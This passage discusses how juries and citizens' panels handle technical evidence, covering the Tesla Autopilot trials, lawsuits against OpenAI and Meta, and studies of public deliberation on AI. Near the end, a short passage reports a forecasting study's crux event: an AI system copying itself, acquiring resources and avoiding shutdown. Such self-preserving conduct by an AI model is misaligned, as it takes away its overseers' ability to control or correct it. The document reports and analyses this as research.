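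Two jurors explained the verdict to Roy, Levine and Jin in *Exclusive-Tesla’s Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot*. The foreperson, Olivia Apsher, pointed to the car's audible and visual warnings. Mitchell Vasseur said Tesla had been adamant that drivers must always pay attention. Apsher would love to have Autopilot in her car, while Vasseur would never use it and avoids even cruise control. A shared liking for the technology therefore doesn't explain why they agreed.

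Both jurors talked about who was responsible for the car, not why it had swerved. Hsu's lawyer objected that the alert to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before the car hit the kerb. If so, the alert came too late to help her, and neither juror addressed this in their published remarks. They may have thought the earlier warnings in the manual and on the screen were enough.

The Riverside jury faced a more technical dispute about why the car had turned sharply off the freeway, and each side called the other's explanation impossible. Nayak (2023), in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault*, reports that the passengers' lawyer blamed an excessive steering command from Autopilot and cited an internal Tesla safety analysis from 2017. Tesla's lawyer replied that the wheels could have reached a 43-degree angle in the time available only if someone in the car had turned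 the steering wheel. Tesla also said that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on.

To choose between the explanations, a juror would need to know the angle, how fast the car's motor can turn the wheel, and how fast a person can. The juror would probably have to take both speeds from an expert. But the passengers had to prove their case, so a juror who couldn't choose should have found for Tesla. The jury reached its verdict on the fourth day by nine votes to three, the smallest majority that California accepts in a civil trial.

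InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* points out that the jury considered only a manufacturing defect, a fault that makes a product differ from its intended design. The jury did not have to decide whether the design itself encouraged drivers to misuse Autopilot. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Carrier Management (2023), took both California verdicts as a sign that juries still hold the person in the driver's seat responsible.

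### What the Miami jury heard

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator until the car reached 62 miles per hour, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then pursued claims against Tesla.

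Many of the facts were easy to follow, and the two sides agreed on several of them before the trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists them:

- The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert about them nor used its emergency brakes.
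- The manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla's software let drivers use Autopilot on two-lane roads like this one.
- In three months, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off when a driver ignores warnings to pay attention. He often got it back by stopping, putting the car in park and then in drive again. One of the strikeouts came on the day of the crash.

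It was much harder to say whether a different design would have prevented the crash. Two experts for the plaintiffs, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, testified that the car should have had three features it lacked: *geofencing*, which restricts Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for; a camera to check that the driver was watching the road; and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

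Tesla (2025) responded in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict. It said that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, but only one, a Cadillac that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, used geofencing, and only four had such a camera. It argued that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. It also said that none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed in tests, and that the plaintiffs never named one that could.

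This is one side's account, but it is a good reply to the complaint about braking and a weaker one to the other two. If Autopilot had been disabled on that road, or had locked McGee out for longer after a strikeout, the car would not have needed to stop by itself. A driver who knew he had to steer might have left the phone on the floor.

Nobody can be sure what McGee would have done in a different car. Cummings conceded before the trial that it would be speculative to say McGee would have stayed off his phone without Autopilot, and Moore accepted that McGee might have crashed anyway. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot. But McGee's 23 strikeouts in three months suggest that he had come to rely on the system. The jurors had to predict how he would have behaved, and engineering knowledge helps only a little with that.

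The jurors also heard a lot of evidence about Tesla's character. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the plaintiffs relied heavily on public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, including a claim that the car could detect an alien spaceship in the road. McGee testified that he wasn't sure he had heard Musk's comments and didn't think they had influenced his purchase. According to WLRN (2025), whether to trust Tesla came up several times, including in closing arguments. The court dismissed one juror after Tesla's lawyers found a hostile post about Musk on the juror's social media.

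Tesla blames the verdict on this material, evidence of other accidents and an accusation that it had hidden data from the crash. Tesla notes that the judge had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Two outside specialists, the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson, gave other reasons in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025): Tesla's marketing, its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads and its weak monitoring of drivers. They added that the victims, unlike a Tesla owner, had never agreed to take part. Koopman had not yet seen a transcript and called his view a "hot take".

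All of these explanations come from people who were not on the jury, some of whom have a stake in the appeal. The jury decided in less than a day, which could equally reflect a strong technical case or anger at Musk. A safety panel could leave a more useful record by writing down its finding on each alleged flaw and the reasons for it.

The dispute over data also shows how access to the original records can help a critic. Koopman explained that a Tesla sends some data to the company after a crash, but a memory card behind the dashboard holds a fuller record. He guessed that the plaintiffs' expert had recovered the missing data from that card. If so, the jury saw evidence it would have missed had the expert relied on the company's copy. An AI model's logs are usually on the developer's own computers, so a critic has no such card to recover them from.

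### Why the verdicts can differ without conflicting

The three juries answered different questions about different crashes, so all three verdicts could be right. A car can leave the factory exactly as its designers intended, as the Riverside jury found, and still have a design that lets inattentive drivers rely on it too much.

The outcome also depends on who sues. Like the California juries, the Miami jury found the driver mainly at fault, assigning 67% of the blame to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that a driver with 67% of the blame would have collected nothing in most states. The same opinion of Autopilot could therefore have cost Tesla nothing,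 rather than $243 million, if the injured person had been the driver instead of a bystander.

Three trials are also too few to show that juries are consistent. The Riverside jury split nine to three, so another jury hearing the same evidence might have failed to reach a verdict. Researchers could test this by showing one Autopilot case to many mock juries.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the Miami verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A judge reviewing a verdict asks only whether a reasonable jury could have reached it, so her ruling is weaker support for the jury than the 1966 study, in which judges recorded the verdicts they would have reached themselves.

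Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that Florida law doesn't require features that ordinary buyers would not have expected in 2019. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict. If it doesn't, they want it to limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's case page, last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

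These arguments are mostly about what the law requires of a manufacturer and how severely a jury may punish one, so Tesla could win or lose on either point regardless of how well the jurors understood the technical evidence.

### Cases about something other than the technology

A trial can involve an AI company without requiring the jury to judge an AI system. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original structure as a nonprofit, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony in the spring of 2026. The nine jurors took only two hours to agree that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, so it did not bind the judge, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors decided only whether Musk had missed a three-year deadline, a factual question that needs no technical training,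 and never decided whether OpenAI had broken its commitments.

Jurors in the case against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, returned a $6 million verdict in March 2026. They did not find Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credible. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, thinks this was because he put a well-prepared witness off his guard, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The jurors may have had good reasons, such as answers that contradicted each other. But if they judged Zuckerberg mainly by how he behaved under pressure, they used the kind of cue that Brewer warned about, which Lanier had helped to produce. It isn't clear how much their opinion of Zuckerberg affected the verdict.

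Lawsuits over deaths that families blame on ChatGPT could lead juries to examine the technology more closely. In early December 2026, KQED reported that families with cases in a San Francisco court were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One of them is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says ChatGPT made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He also says the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions.

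Jurors should treat that number as carefully as OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. They would need to read the conversations to see who introduced the words and how ChatGPT used them, which they could do without an expert. To decide whether a better safeguard would have changed what happened, they would have to make the same kind of prediction as the Miami jury.

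### Citizens' panels

Citizens' panels have mostly answered questions about values and policy. In autumn 2023, when the British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety, the organisation Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI with eleven members of the British public. They attended public events around the summit, questioned speakers and recommended measures including a global body to govern AI and a larger role for citizens in British decisions about it.

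Recommendations like these can be thoughtful or careless, but no test result could show that they are correct. The panel did not have to judge whether a particular model was safe or whether an evaluation supported its conclusion. Its work is good evidence that people without technical training can discuss how to govern AI after a few days of preparation, but it is almost no evidence of how well they can tell good research from bad.

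For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) organised two juries of 18 citizens in Britain, each of which met for five days. The jurors learned about three kinds of AI system. The most accurate kind was the least able to explain its decisions. The jurors then voted on which kind they would prefer in each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys with patients, screening job applicants, and deciding whether an offender should go into a rehabilitation programme.

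In the two medical situations, the jurors preferred accuracy to explanations. In the other two, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, reasoning that an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time and help people find bias in the system. Specialists often assume that patients insist on explanations, so the result was useful to people who write rules for medical AI.

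The researchers told the jurors how accurate each system was. Kantrowitz wanted this division of work, in which experts supply the facts and lay people choose between the consequences. The jurors seem to have done their part well, since they gave reasons that fitted each situation instead of applying one rule to all four. But they never had to ask whether the accuracy figures were right. A stroke system might score well on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. Noticing this might change a panel's vote, but the experiment doesn't show whether these jurors would have noticed it.

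Landemore's proposed assembly on the pace of AI development would have a harder job. To choose a pace sensibly, its members would need some view of how dangerous the next models are, and experts would not agree on a single figure for that.

### When experts and sceptics argue for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, tested whether long discussion could bring people closer to agreement about the danger from AI. Its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a discussion among 22 people. One group was made up of specialists worried about AI, and the other of sceptics, mainly *superforecasters*, who have excellent records of predicting events in many fields. Most of the sceptics were therefore laypeople on AI, though far better at estimating probabilities than a typical jury.

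The worried group estimated a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable disaster) by 2100, and the sceptics estimated 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project, although the participants read each other's arguments and worked together to find out why they disagreed.

They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. A safety panel would receive test results of this kind, so even accurate evidence about a model might leave panel members still disagreeing sharply if they began with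 very different views of the world.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, for example by causing a large fall in population or wellbeing, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could transform the world.

A panel that heard from both groups would have trouble using the signs of expertise that philosophers recommend to choose between them. The specialists know more about AI, while the superforecasters have better-documented track records, though on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The exchange had no judge, so we can't tell from it whom a panel would have believed. A panel that chose a side would have to wait until 2100 to learn whether the catastrophe had happened, and if it hadn't, that would be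 compatible with estimates of both 0.12% and 20%.
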